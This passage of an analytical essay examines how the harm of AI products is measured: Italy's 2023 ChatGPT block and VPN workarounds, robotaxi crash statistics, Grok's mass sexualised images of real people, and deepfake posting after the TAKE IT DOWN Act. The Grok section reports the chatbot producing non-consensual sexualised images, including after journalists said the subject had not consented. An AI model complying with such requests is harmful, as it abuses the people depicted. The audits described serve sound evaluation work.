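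A gap of this size could still be due to chance. A common check is to repeat the comparison for countries that had no block. If many of them also differ from their artificial versions by 7 or more, the Italian gap is little evidence that the block had an effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky used a more general version, with data on 25 EU countries. It estimates the ups and downs that countries share, and then how strongly Italy responds to each. They had data for only 15 working days before the block, which is a short period for estimating Italy's usual pattern.

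On the first working day of the block, Italian Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than predicted, on a scale that runs from 0 to 100 in each country. Over the week they averaged 21 points higher. The scale measures changes in interest, but not how many people searched or went on to use a VPN.

The number of people using Tor in the standard way did not change noticeably, but the number who reached it through bridges, entry points that Tor does not list publicly, rose by about 10 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that Italians chose bridges because they are harder for firewalls to identify. This explanation is doubtful, because a bridge hides only the point where traffic enters Tor. OpenAI would have seen the point where it left, which is publicly listed with or without a bridge. The Tor figures also don't show which websites people visited. Together with the searches, they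 suggest that some Italians got around the block, but they don't show how many.

Getting around the block would make its effect on programmers look smaller than it was. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking only at the first week, when they expected few people to be using VPNs yet. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, so the check is weak.

### Did the block prevent harm?

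The block came after the leak that started the investigation, so it could only have protected Italians from a new one. ChatGPT had been public for about 16 weeks when the leak happened. If leaks came at random about once every 16 weeks, the chance of another in any four weeks would be about 22 percent. So even a perfect block would probably have had no new leak to protect against.

The block could also do little about training. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99 percent of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources, such as a large archive of web pages. Blocking Italian users did not remove any data that OpenAI had already collected. At most, it kept their new conversations out of later training, unless they used a VPN.

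The block probably kept some children from seeing unsuitable answers, because children without a VPN could not use ChatGPT. But nobody knows how many such answers they would have received, or whether the answers would have hurt them. OpenAI had not checked ages before the block, so its records could not reliably separate children's conversations from adults'.

A researcher might use outside records, such as calls to a children's helpline. Suppose an Italian helpline gets 200 calls a month about online harm, and ChatGPT causes 2 percent of them. A complete block would prevent 4 calls a month, but the monthly count typically varies by about 14 in either direction by chance alone. The study of programmers was far easier because GitHub recorded the daily work of thousands of people.

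People getting around the block would distort a study of harm in two ways. If three in ten of the affected children kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, the block would prevent about 3 calls instead of 4. And if the researcher used OpenAI's records, which might sort users by apparent location, a child in Italy using a VPN could be counted as being in France. Harm would then appear to fall in Italy and rise in France, and the block would be credited with preventing harm that had only been recorded in the wrong country.

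### One country's order and everybody's product

The changes OpenAI made to restore ChatGPT in Italy may have mattered more than the four-week block. They lasted and directly addressed the Garante's complaints. But a comparison between countries would probably miss their effect, because many of the changes also applied outside Italy.

The Garante had required OpenAI to offer several of the new tools "at least" to people connecting from Italy. OpenAI gave the objection form to users across Europe. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that OpenAI also told the Garante it had given some of the new information to people outside Europe. Changing a product for a whole region would often be simpler for a company than maintaining a separate version for one country.

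Because of this spillover, difference-in-differences would show no effect from the Italian order if the changes reduced privacy complaints equally in Italy and France. Countries outside Europe would be a better comparison, though still an imperfect one because some of the changes reached them too.

OpenAI might have made some of the changes even without the block. By its own account, it had started to document its legal basis for using people's data in January 2023 and had a draft by 24 February. Other European authorities also opened proceedings over the same conduct before passing them to Ireland. The order probably brought the changes forward, since OpenAI made them within weeks of a deadline.

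OpenAI kept one measure limited to Italy. In the autumn of 2023 it hired the company Yoti to verify the ages of users there. Users could scan an identity document, use a credit card, or take a selfie from which software estimated their age. This would be a better natural experiment than the block for studying harm to minors, because it lasted longer and did not apply to users in France and Portugal. A researcher would still need counts of harm to minors in each country, made the same way before and after the change.

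Google's chatbot Bard reached the European Union in July 2023 and Anthropic's Claude in May 2024, although both had launched elsewhere in the spring of 2023. These delays allowed further comparisons, but Bonabi and colleagues used the dates only to show that Italian programmers had no similar chatbot to switch to during the block. They did not measure harm.

Such delays last longer than the Italian block, but a company chooses where to launch late, and may do so where it expects the most trouble with regulators. Europeans could also use ChatGPT throughout both delays, so comparing Europe with the United States would estimate the harm from adding one more chatbot. That harm could be close to zero even if chatbots as a whole did a lot of harm.

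## Crash rates of self-driving cars from different companies

American companies have had to report their self-driving cars' crashes to the federal government since 2021, and Waymo also publishes its cars' mileage. Few other uses of AI have such good records of harm. Nobody counted the harm that ChatGPT did in Italy, for example. The records are convincing evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but they are much less useful for ranking companies or identifying which of a company's safeguards prevent crashes.

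Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project. It opened a driverless taxi (robotaxi) service in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Its cars do all the driving within a limited area, which engineers call Level 4 automation. The systems most people can buy are Level 2, meaning they steer and brake while a human driver watches the road. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox run smaller robotaxi services. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024.

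### The crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued its crash-reporting order in June 2021 to help it find defects. The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A company must report a crash if its automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The deadline is five days if the crash killed somebody, sent somebody to hospital, set off an airbag, or hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For self-driving cars, the same deadline applies if a vehicle had to be towed.

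Companies must report less serious crashes of their self-driving cars monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they have to report only crashes in which their car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Late or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 a day.

The $1,000 threshold dates from June 2025. Before then, companies had to report even a scrape to a car's underside as it turned into a car park. They no longer have to report another driver gently bumping a stationary robotaxi. A company's crash count could therefore have dropped that summer without any improvement in its driving. Tesla launched its robotaxis that month, so nearly all its reports fall under the new rule, whereas all of Cruise's fall under the old one.

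Companies may ask NHTSA not to publish the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, or the written account of the crash. Researchers need the version to evaluate a software update, and the account to judge how serious the crash was and who caused it.

The order does not require companies to disclose how far their cars drive, so outsiders cannot tell how safe Zoox's cars are. The company had 10 crashes between 2021 and 2024 that were serious enough for a driver to report to the police. That is 5 crashes per million miles if its cars drove 2 million miles, which is slightly worse than human drivers, but only 1 per million if they drove 10 million, which is far better than human drivers.

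Several organisations asked for changes when NHTSA sought to renew the order. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add mileage, near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) or independent checks of the reports. It described the order as an early warning of defects and said it had not designed it for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It also said it could ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

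### Waymo against human drivers

The most useful independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's crashes between 2021 and 2024 with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas and years. They removed duplicate reports and incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or there was no crash. This left 736 crashes from all companies. They then read the accounts and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

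Only 22 percent passed this test, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. Waymo had 89 of them, 64 with nobody at the wheel. Its driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in that time, so the comparison runs as follows:

- Waymo's rate was 64 ÷ 50, or 1.28 crashes per million miles.
- The human rate was 4.06 per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).
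- Dividing 1.28 by 4.06 gives 0.32, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower.

Waymo might have had a few more or fewer than 64 crashes by luck. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the count is 49.3 to 81.7. Over 50 million miles, that is 0.99 to 1.63 crashes per million miles, or 60 to 76 percent below the human rate. The human rate adds almost no uncertainty because it comes from 222 billion miles and about 900,000 crashes.

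This interval allows for chance but not for mistakes in judging the accounts. But Waymo would have needed 203 crashes to match human drivers, so mistakes could explain the whole difference only if the reviewers had wrongly left out 139. There is probably some error in the other direction too, because many people never report crashes that they should, so the police records lack some crashes of the kind that the reviewers counted against Waymo.

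Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It uses outcomes that both people and companies record fairly reliably, such as injuries and airbag deployments, and includes crashes regardless of fault. The expected numbers are for average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. In the first three rows, they are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo gives.

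| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

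The reduction is smallest when another driver hits the self-driving car from behind, the kind of crash the car can do least to avoid. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human-driven cars did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often.

Serious crashes are so rare that the estimate depends on a few cases. By the same method as before, a count of 3 has a confidence interval from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and doesn't count a crash as serious until it has the report. Three more cases would lower the estimated reduction from 95 to 90 percent. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough to make one meaningful.

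Empty cars cannot explain much of the reduction in injuries. Some of Waymo's cars have no one inside because they are on their way to a passenger or a charger, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags go off in empty cars too, and the reduction in crashes that set off airbags is the same.

### Adjusting the human benchmark

Waymo's crash reductions depend as much on the human benchmark as on Waymo's own crashes. The benchmark starts from police records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles, and it excludes freeways because the comparison is limited to Waymo's driving on ordinary streets.

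The next adjustment is for where in the city the cars drive. In an invented example, human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 in the suburbs. They do a quarter of their driving in the centre, so their average is 3. A robotaxi company does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, where human drivers with the same mix of streets would average 5 (¾ × 6 + ¼ × 2). If the company's cars have 3 crashes per million miles, they match the city average but crash 40 percent less often than human drivers would on the same streets.

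The last adjustment is for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 percent of all injury crashes. It raises Waymo's benchmark from about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles in police records to 3.77. Without it, the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. The 32 percent is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries in this way, so if the police miss some of those crashes, the estimated reductions are too small.

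The results for each city show how much the benchmark matters.

| | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Human benchmark | Reduction | Reduction in police-reportable crashes, IIHS, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% increase |

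Waymo's injury rate is nearly the same in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The reduction compared with human drivers is larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high. Yet San Francisco has one of the worst results in the IIHS study. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable may explain this. If drivers in San Francisco seldom report minor crashes, the human rate in police records is too low, and Waymo looks worse than it is. This problem should affect injury crashes less. The result for Austin is based on very few miles because Waymo had only just started there.

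No adjustment makes the two groups of drivers identical. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the traffic counts are yearly averages. The human drivers include people who were drunk or half asleep, and many drove older cars. On the same page, Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that took the age of the cars into account. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

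The average driver is a suitable counterfactual for estimating what would happen if Waymo replaced a random sample of traffic. But a passenger who would otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi needs a comparison with taxi drivers, and no public records give both taxi drivers' crashes and their mileage.

### Comparing the companies

A ranking of robotaxi companies would need the same figures from each, and at present only Waymo comes close to providing them.

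| | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | Driverless miles disclosed | Written accounts of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 89, of which 64 driverless | 271.3 million by June 2026 | Public |
| Zoox | 10 | None | Public at least in part |
| Cruise | 50 | None for the IIHS study | Public at least in part |
| Tesla | Service began in 2025 | 380,000 by July 2026 | Withheld until May 2026 |

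The boldest claims have been about Tesla. Fortune (2026) counted 14 robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, at a time when Tesla still had an employee on board as a safety monitor. It compared this with an average of one crash every 500,000 miles for American drivers and concluded that the robotaxis crashed about eight times as often.

This comparison is unfair to Tesla in at least two ways. One crash per 500,000 miles is close to the national rate of about 1.9 crashes per million vehicle miles, but that rate counts each crash once, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Counting every vehicle in a crash, as Tesla's rate does, gives a national rate of 3.3 per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have 2.6 crashes in 800,000 miles, and Tesla's rate was about five times as high.

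The other problem is that the national rate covers only crashes that the police recorded, whereas Tesla has to report much smaller ones. If 22 percent of its crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS study, 3 of the 14 would count, compared with the 2.6 expected. The true share may be higher, because the new reporting rule leaves out some minor bumps. The number of crashes is so small that Tesla's robotaxis could have been considerably safer or more dangerous than an average driver.

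Tesla's own claim is no better supported. On an earnings call in July 2026, the company announced 380,000 miles without a safety monitor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Tesla did not define "notable". If it meant a crash with an injury, human drivers in Austin would average about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance and would have none 29 percent of the time.

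*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, counts the company's crashes in NHTSA's data. Robotaxis without a monitor had 3 crashes a month from May to July 2026, 9 in August and 6 in September. The article treats the increase as a decline in safety, but it also says, without giving a source, that the robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles in total by the end of September. If that figure and Tesla's are both right, the robotaxis drove about four times as far in the ten weeks after the earnings call as in all the months before it. In that case, their crash rate per mile would have fallen by roughly a third or more, even though the number of crashes rose.

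In May 2026, Tesla released its accounts of all 17 robotaxi crashes. Until then, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could have judged how serious the crashes were. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that Tesla had been the only operator of self-driving cars to withhold every crash account in full. Most of the crashes turned out not to be the automation's fault. According to Electrek, Tesla still withholds nearly all accounts of crashes with its Level 2 systems, while Ford, General Motors, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none.

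According to Motorhead, the accounts also show that a Tesla employee was steering the car remotely in five of the robotaxi crashes, usually because the car had stopped and could not continue by itself. Tesla still reported its automation as engaged in all five. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that at least two of these cars also had a safety monitor on board. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox mention no crashes under remote driving. NHTSA also found that some companies had mislabeled Level 2 systems as self-driving, or self-driving systems as Level 2.

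Tesla and Waymo also drive in different places, so each needs a local benchmark. A single benchmark for Waymo's cars in Phoenix and San Francisco would have been badly wrong for at least one of the cities. Tesla instead compares its Level 2 software with national averages. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA alleging serious statistical problems in Tesla's safety figures.

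### What Cruise left out

All these comparisons rely on companies to describe their own crashes honestly, which Cruise once failed to do. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars three weeks later. Cruise eventually admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine, on top of a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA.

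Cruise's false report would not have affected a simple count of crashes, because Cruise did report that the crash had happened and that its car had hit a pedestrian. But it would have misled anyone who wanted to know how the car had behaved. It described a collision that someone else had caused and the robotaxi could hardly have avoided, when in fact the car had gone on to make the injuries worse. Studies that use the written accounts to decide who contributed to a crash, such as the one by Teoh and colleagues, are therefore more vulnerable to dishonest reporting than studies that count injuries or airbag deployments.

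Serious crashes are hard to hide, since they usually leave a victim, a police report and a damaged vehicle. NHTSA compares companies' reports with police records, press stories and complaints. Nobody outside Waymo checks its mileage in the same way, but a modest exaggeration would not matter much. If its cars had no real safety advantage, Waymo would have to report more than five times their actual mileage to show an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes.

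### One practice or the whole company

Waymo's record in the comparison with human drivers reflects the combined effect of its sensors, software, testing before each release, choice of streets, and staff who advise the cars remotely. As with the package of five practices in Michigan's hospitals, a good overall result does not show which parts were necessary.

Staged expansion is one practice that might deserve some credit. Waymo entered its cities one after another, and its safety record held up as it grew. A peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the same figure. Waymo put the reduction at 92 percent after about 170 million miles, and it was 95 percent after 271 million. The reduction in crashes with any injury was 82 percent at both later points.

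These totals are cumulative, so they can hide a recent change. The reduction in airbag crashes fell from 83 to 82 percent, which implies a reduction of about 80 percent over the latest 100 million miles if the benchmark stayed the same. That is still a very good record for a fast-growing fleet, but nobody knows what would have happened if Waymo had opened in every city at once. Companies that expand slowly may also be more careful in other ways, or may have to expand slowly because their cars perform badly. Comparing companies that expand at different speeds would not separate the effect of speed from these other factors.

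The effect of safety monitors seems easier to study, because Tesla began removing them in January 2026. Its cars had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles with monitors (17.5 per million miles) and 24 in about 2 million miles without them (12 per million miles). A naive comparison would suggest that removing the monitors reduced the crash rate by 31 percent.

Chance alone could explain this change. Even if both mileage estimates are exact, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 65 percent to a rise of about 33 percent. Selection is also likely, because a company tends to remove monitors after its software has improved, and first on the routes it trusts most. The monitors may therefore have prevented many crashes even if the crash rate was higher with them, since they were used on earlier, harder miles.

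Waymo's data cannot settle the matter. In the IIHS study, a person was supervising in 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes, but the study had no mileage for supervised driving, so it could not calculate a crash rate for it.

A company could test the effect of one practice by changing it and keeping everything else the same. It might choose at random which cars carry a monitor, and run all the cars on the same streets in the same weeks with the same software. Or it might remove monitors from one district at a time in a random order, much as the hospitals joined a programme in groups.

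Even Waymo might not drive far enough to show clearly whether a new practice reduces crashes. Suppose a practice reduces its injury crashes by a fifth, from 0.67 to about 0.54 per million miles. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, Waymo would need about 530 million miles with the practice and as many without it. Its cars covered 221 million miles up to March 2026, according to its figures for each city, and about 51 million more in the next three months. At that pace, the test would take about five years. The need for so many miles is also why Waymo combines all its software versions in one comparison, although the latest version may be safer or more dangerous than the average.

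Counting more frequent events would give a faster answer. If cars had 10 minor collisions per million miles, Waymo could detect a 20 percent fall with about 35 million miles on each side of the comparison, or a little over four months of driving. But in 41 percent of the collisions between vehicles or with objects that Waymo reports, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. A practice that prevents such minor collisions may not prevent injuries, so the company would first have to show that reducing one also reduces the other. Near misses with pedestrians or at intersections might be a better guide to injuries, but NHTSA has declined to collect reports of them because of the extra work for companies.

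## Sexualised images made with Grok in early 2026

In the winter of 2025–26, the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns the social network X, where users can address Grok in a post and get a public answer or image. Nobody had to report the sexualised images, unlike self-driving car crashes, which American companies must report, but outsiders could count them because they were public. After an outcry, X restricted the feature in two steps. Before the restrictions, one group classed 65 percent of Grok's images as sexualised. Afterwards, another group found non-consensual intimate imagery in 3 percent of image conversations. These figures measure different things, so they do not show how much the restrictions achieved.

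### The surge and the restrictions

The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that X introduced a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December 2025. Users could type a few words asking Grok to put the person in a photograph in a bikini or take off her clothes. Such requests had been growing throughout December, and they rose sharply on the 31st, when Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about fourteen times as many.

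X then let only paying subscribers make images through Grok's account. Conger and colleagues date this change to 8 January, while most other sources date it to 9 January. On 14 January X added technical limits meant to stop the account from showing real people in revealing clothing. Neither step covered Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by 12 January, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European research group AI Forensics. The Philippines also blocked it that month. These blocks make a poor natural experiment because X changed Grok for everyone at about the same time. A national block also restricts the people who request images, while the victims may live anywhere. Someone in Australia could still request an image of a woman in Jakarta. Some users can also get around a block,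 as happened in Italy in 2023.

X also said it would refuse such requests in countries where the images are illegal, according to a news agency report carried by LexisNexis. This could allow a better comparison, since the same chatbot would follow different rules in different countries on the same day. But researchers would need data on requests and refusals in each country, and the main counts of Grok's images are not broken down by country.

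### From 65 percent to 3 percent

The 65 percent comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, which took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days after the feature arrived. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised and that 101 of those probably showed children. Scaled up, that is about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 of children. Because the sample contained so few images of children, sampling error alone could put that last figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

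The 3 percent figure comes from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), which sampled public conversations with Grok in February and March and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 where a user seemed to have asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok seemed to have complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041. The share is 2.94 percent without the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

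Two other groups used AI models to classify some of the January images. Conger and colleagues classified 525,000 for the *New York Times*. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, classified 20,000 for AI Forensics, which later repeated the measurement.

| | Dates | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images showing a person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
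| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to about 8 January | Images showing a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or coated in suggestive fluid | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Images showing women in a sexualised way | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13 and 14 January | Images showing a person in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok complied | About 3% |

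The first three measurements cover overlapping days but range from 41 to 65 percent. Much of that spread must come from their different definitions. For example, the *New York Times* counted only women and aimed for a cautious estimate, whereas the Center also counted men and children.

Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition than the Center did. The Center looked at neither the requests nor the original photographs, so its 65 percent can include people whom Grok invented, people already wearing a bikini in the original, and people who wanted such a picture of themselves. Fontana and colleagues counted a conversation only if the request and the result both sexualised a real person. They judged consent by whether users wrote about the person as themselves or as somebody else, which is a reasonable clue but not proof.

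Nobody has counted how many of January's image conversations met the narrow definition, so we cannot measure any fall under it. If 30 percent did, the share fell by nine-tenths, to 3 percent. If 6 percent did, it halved, and if 3 percent did, it did not change. Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the share rose, fell or stayed the same, because their data begin after both of X's restrictions.

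The best evidence of a real fall comes from two measurements by AI Forensics, which show the share of people in minimal attire dropping from about half to below 10 percent. AI Forensics takes this as a sign that X had added some safeguards. These safeguards are unlikely to be the limits that X announced on 14 January, because the second measurement covers only that day and the day before. X may have added them earlier without announcing them.

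The restriction to paying subscribers could also have lowered the share by changing who made requests. Verified users, who mostly pay for X, made 22 percent of requests before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. Suppose only 10 percent of their images had ever shown people in minimal attire. The figure for everyone else would then have been about 65 percent, to give the overall 53 percent, and the share would have dropped to 10 percent as soon as the others lost access, even if Grok's refusals had not changed. Comparing verified users before and after the restriction would remove this effect, but not the effect of the craze fading, which would probably have lowered the numbers eventually anyway.

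A share also doesn't measure how many people were harmed. At the height of the surge, Grok posted almost 490,000 images a day, and the restriction to subscribers reduced that number considerably. The number of sexualised images on X therefore probably fell by more than the share did.

To build a consistent series, researchers would apply one definition to a random sample of Grok's images every week, starting before 29 December. They would keep each image with its request and original photograph, since nobody can judge consent from the image alone. They would also report the total number of images, separate paying users from others, and cover the app and website as well as X.

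The definition would have to be precise. Conger and colleagues found that after 14 January, Grok's account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still made images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A one-piece swimsuit could count as revealing clothing under the Center's definition, so the Center's percentage might hardly change even if the images became less explicit. The same people should also classify the images from both periods. When three members of Fontana's team independently judged 200 conversations, they sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person.

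Somebody could still build part of this series by applying the method of Fontana and colleagues to the January samples. The Center and AI Forensics would need to have saved the images and be able to match them with the requests, because collecting them again from X would miss any that users or X have since deleted. Fontana and colleagues lost the images from 1,436 conversations to such deletions. Even if all of these had been abusive, the abusive share of conversations in their study would have stayed below 6 percent, but the losses from January could be much larger.

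### Did other developers' safeguards prevent the same harm?

No other large chatbot had a scandal of this size, possibly because the others had better safeguards. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) describes the most direct evidence, a test that nine journalists ran after X had announced its restrictions. They asked Grok to alter photographs and often told it that the person pictured had not agreed. According to Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in one round and for 29 of 43 in a later one.

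The rate fell from 82 to 67 percent between the rounds, and Reuters could not tell why. If Grok had not changed, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

The Independent reports that the journalists also put identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. Differences between users affect most comparisons of developers. For example, Grok and ChatGPT may attract people who want different things. In this test the same people asked for the same things, so the difference in the answers came from the products.

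The rivals' safeguards were not perfect. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a *WIRED* investigation which found that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a later test in which Gemini rejected one request but eventually produced an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. Even a chatbot that refuses 43 out of 43 test requests might grant up to about 7 percent of similar ones, which would be a large number if millions of people asked.

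An audit measures how often a chatbot complies with a request, but the harm also depends on how many people ask and who sees the result. Grok differed from its rivals in both respects.

Fontana and colleagues explain that someone making such an image previously had to find a suitable tool, obtain a photograph, make the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, users could do all of this with a single public reply. Bouchaud found that 95 percent of the posts addressing Grok were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else's post. The victim and her followers could see the image at once, and other users could see how easily they might do the same.

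Promotion also seems to have mattered. Grok was already granting such requests in December, so weak safeguards alone cannot explain why it made fourteen times as many images in the nine days that followed. The editing feature and Musk's posts are better explanations, but they came only two days apart, which makes their effects hard to separate. The timing slightly favours the posts, since interest rose sharply the day he posted, though any new feature needs time to spread.

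A hypothetical example shows how these causes combine. A chatbot that works in private gets 10,000 requests a day for sexualised images of real people, and one that posts in public and has a famous promoter gets 200,000. A strict safeguard lets through 1 percent of the requests, and a weak one lets through 80 percent.

| | Private chatbot | Public, promoted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Strict safeguard | 100 images a day | 2,000 images a day |
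| Weak safeguard | 8,000 images a day | 160,000 images a day |

Suppose the private chatbot has the strict safeguard and the public one has the weak safeguard, roughly like ChatGPT and Grok. The private chatbot would make 8,000 images a day without its safeguard, so the safeguard prevents 7,900. Comparing the two chatbots would wrongly credit it with preventing 159,900. The same safeguard on the public chatbot would prevent 158,000. Other developers' safeguards therefore probably prevented much less harm than Grok caused, but similar safeguards on Grok could have prevented most of that harm.

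Nobody can put real numbers in this table, because ChatGPT's images appear in private conversations and outsiders do not know how many people asked for such pictures or got them. Part of the contrast in the public record may come from how much people looked, since anybody could search X for Grok's images.

The causes are also hard to separate because the same management controlled them all. CNN reported, as Indicator notes, that Musk had complained about restrictions on Grok's image tools shortly before the surge. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An owner who dislikes restrictions may both weaken the safeguards and promote the feature.

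Comparisons within Grok would make a cleaner test. Its X account kept posting publicly after 14 January, so daily counts of requests and refusals before and after that date would show the effect of the new limits in the same setting. Comparing the account with Grok's website would help show the effect of public posting. AI Forensics examined 2,000 Grok conversations from outside the X account and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, but it gives no total for the website.

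### A new American law and three forums

The United States had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act before the surge. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them when somebody reports them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined whether people posted fewer fakes once the law was certain to pass.

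The study covered three forums from November 2024 to September 2025: the anonymous message board 4chan and two pornography sites, which it calls Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. It dated the change to 28 April 2025, when the House of Representatives passed the bill. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, shut down after a service provider dropped it. The study treats the two events as one and cannot separate their effects.

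They estimated the counterfactual with synthetic control, as the economists had for Italy, but instead of countries they combined sections of the same forum that contained other kinds of pornography. They then repeated the calculation for each of those sections to see how often a gap as striking would appear by chance.

| Section | Average weekly posts compared with the synthetic control | Rank of the departure among the sections tested |
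|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | 737 more | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | 17 more | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more | 1st of 10 |

The increases are large for Website A and 4chan, equal to about half of the section's average weekly posts over the study on Website A and about a third on 4chan. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86 percent asked for fake sexual images of real people, often girlfriends, colleagues or classmates. The rank for 4chan is weaker evidence than the others, because a section has a one in ten chance of coming first among ten by luck.

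These figures are good evidence that passing the law did not noticeably suppress posting on the three forums. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also conclude that the law and the shutdown caused the increases, which is harder to accept.

AI image tools were improving and spreading throughout the period. Better tools make it easier to post fakes but not ordinary photographs or films, so the fakes section could have grown faster than the other sections without any law. The synthetic control cannot remove a trend that affects only the section under study. If this trend was strong enough, the law might have kept posting below the level it would otherwise have reached, even though the total kept rising.

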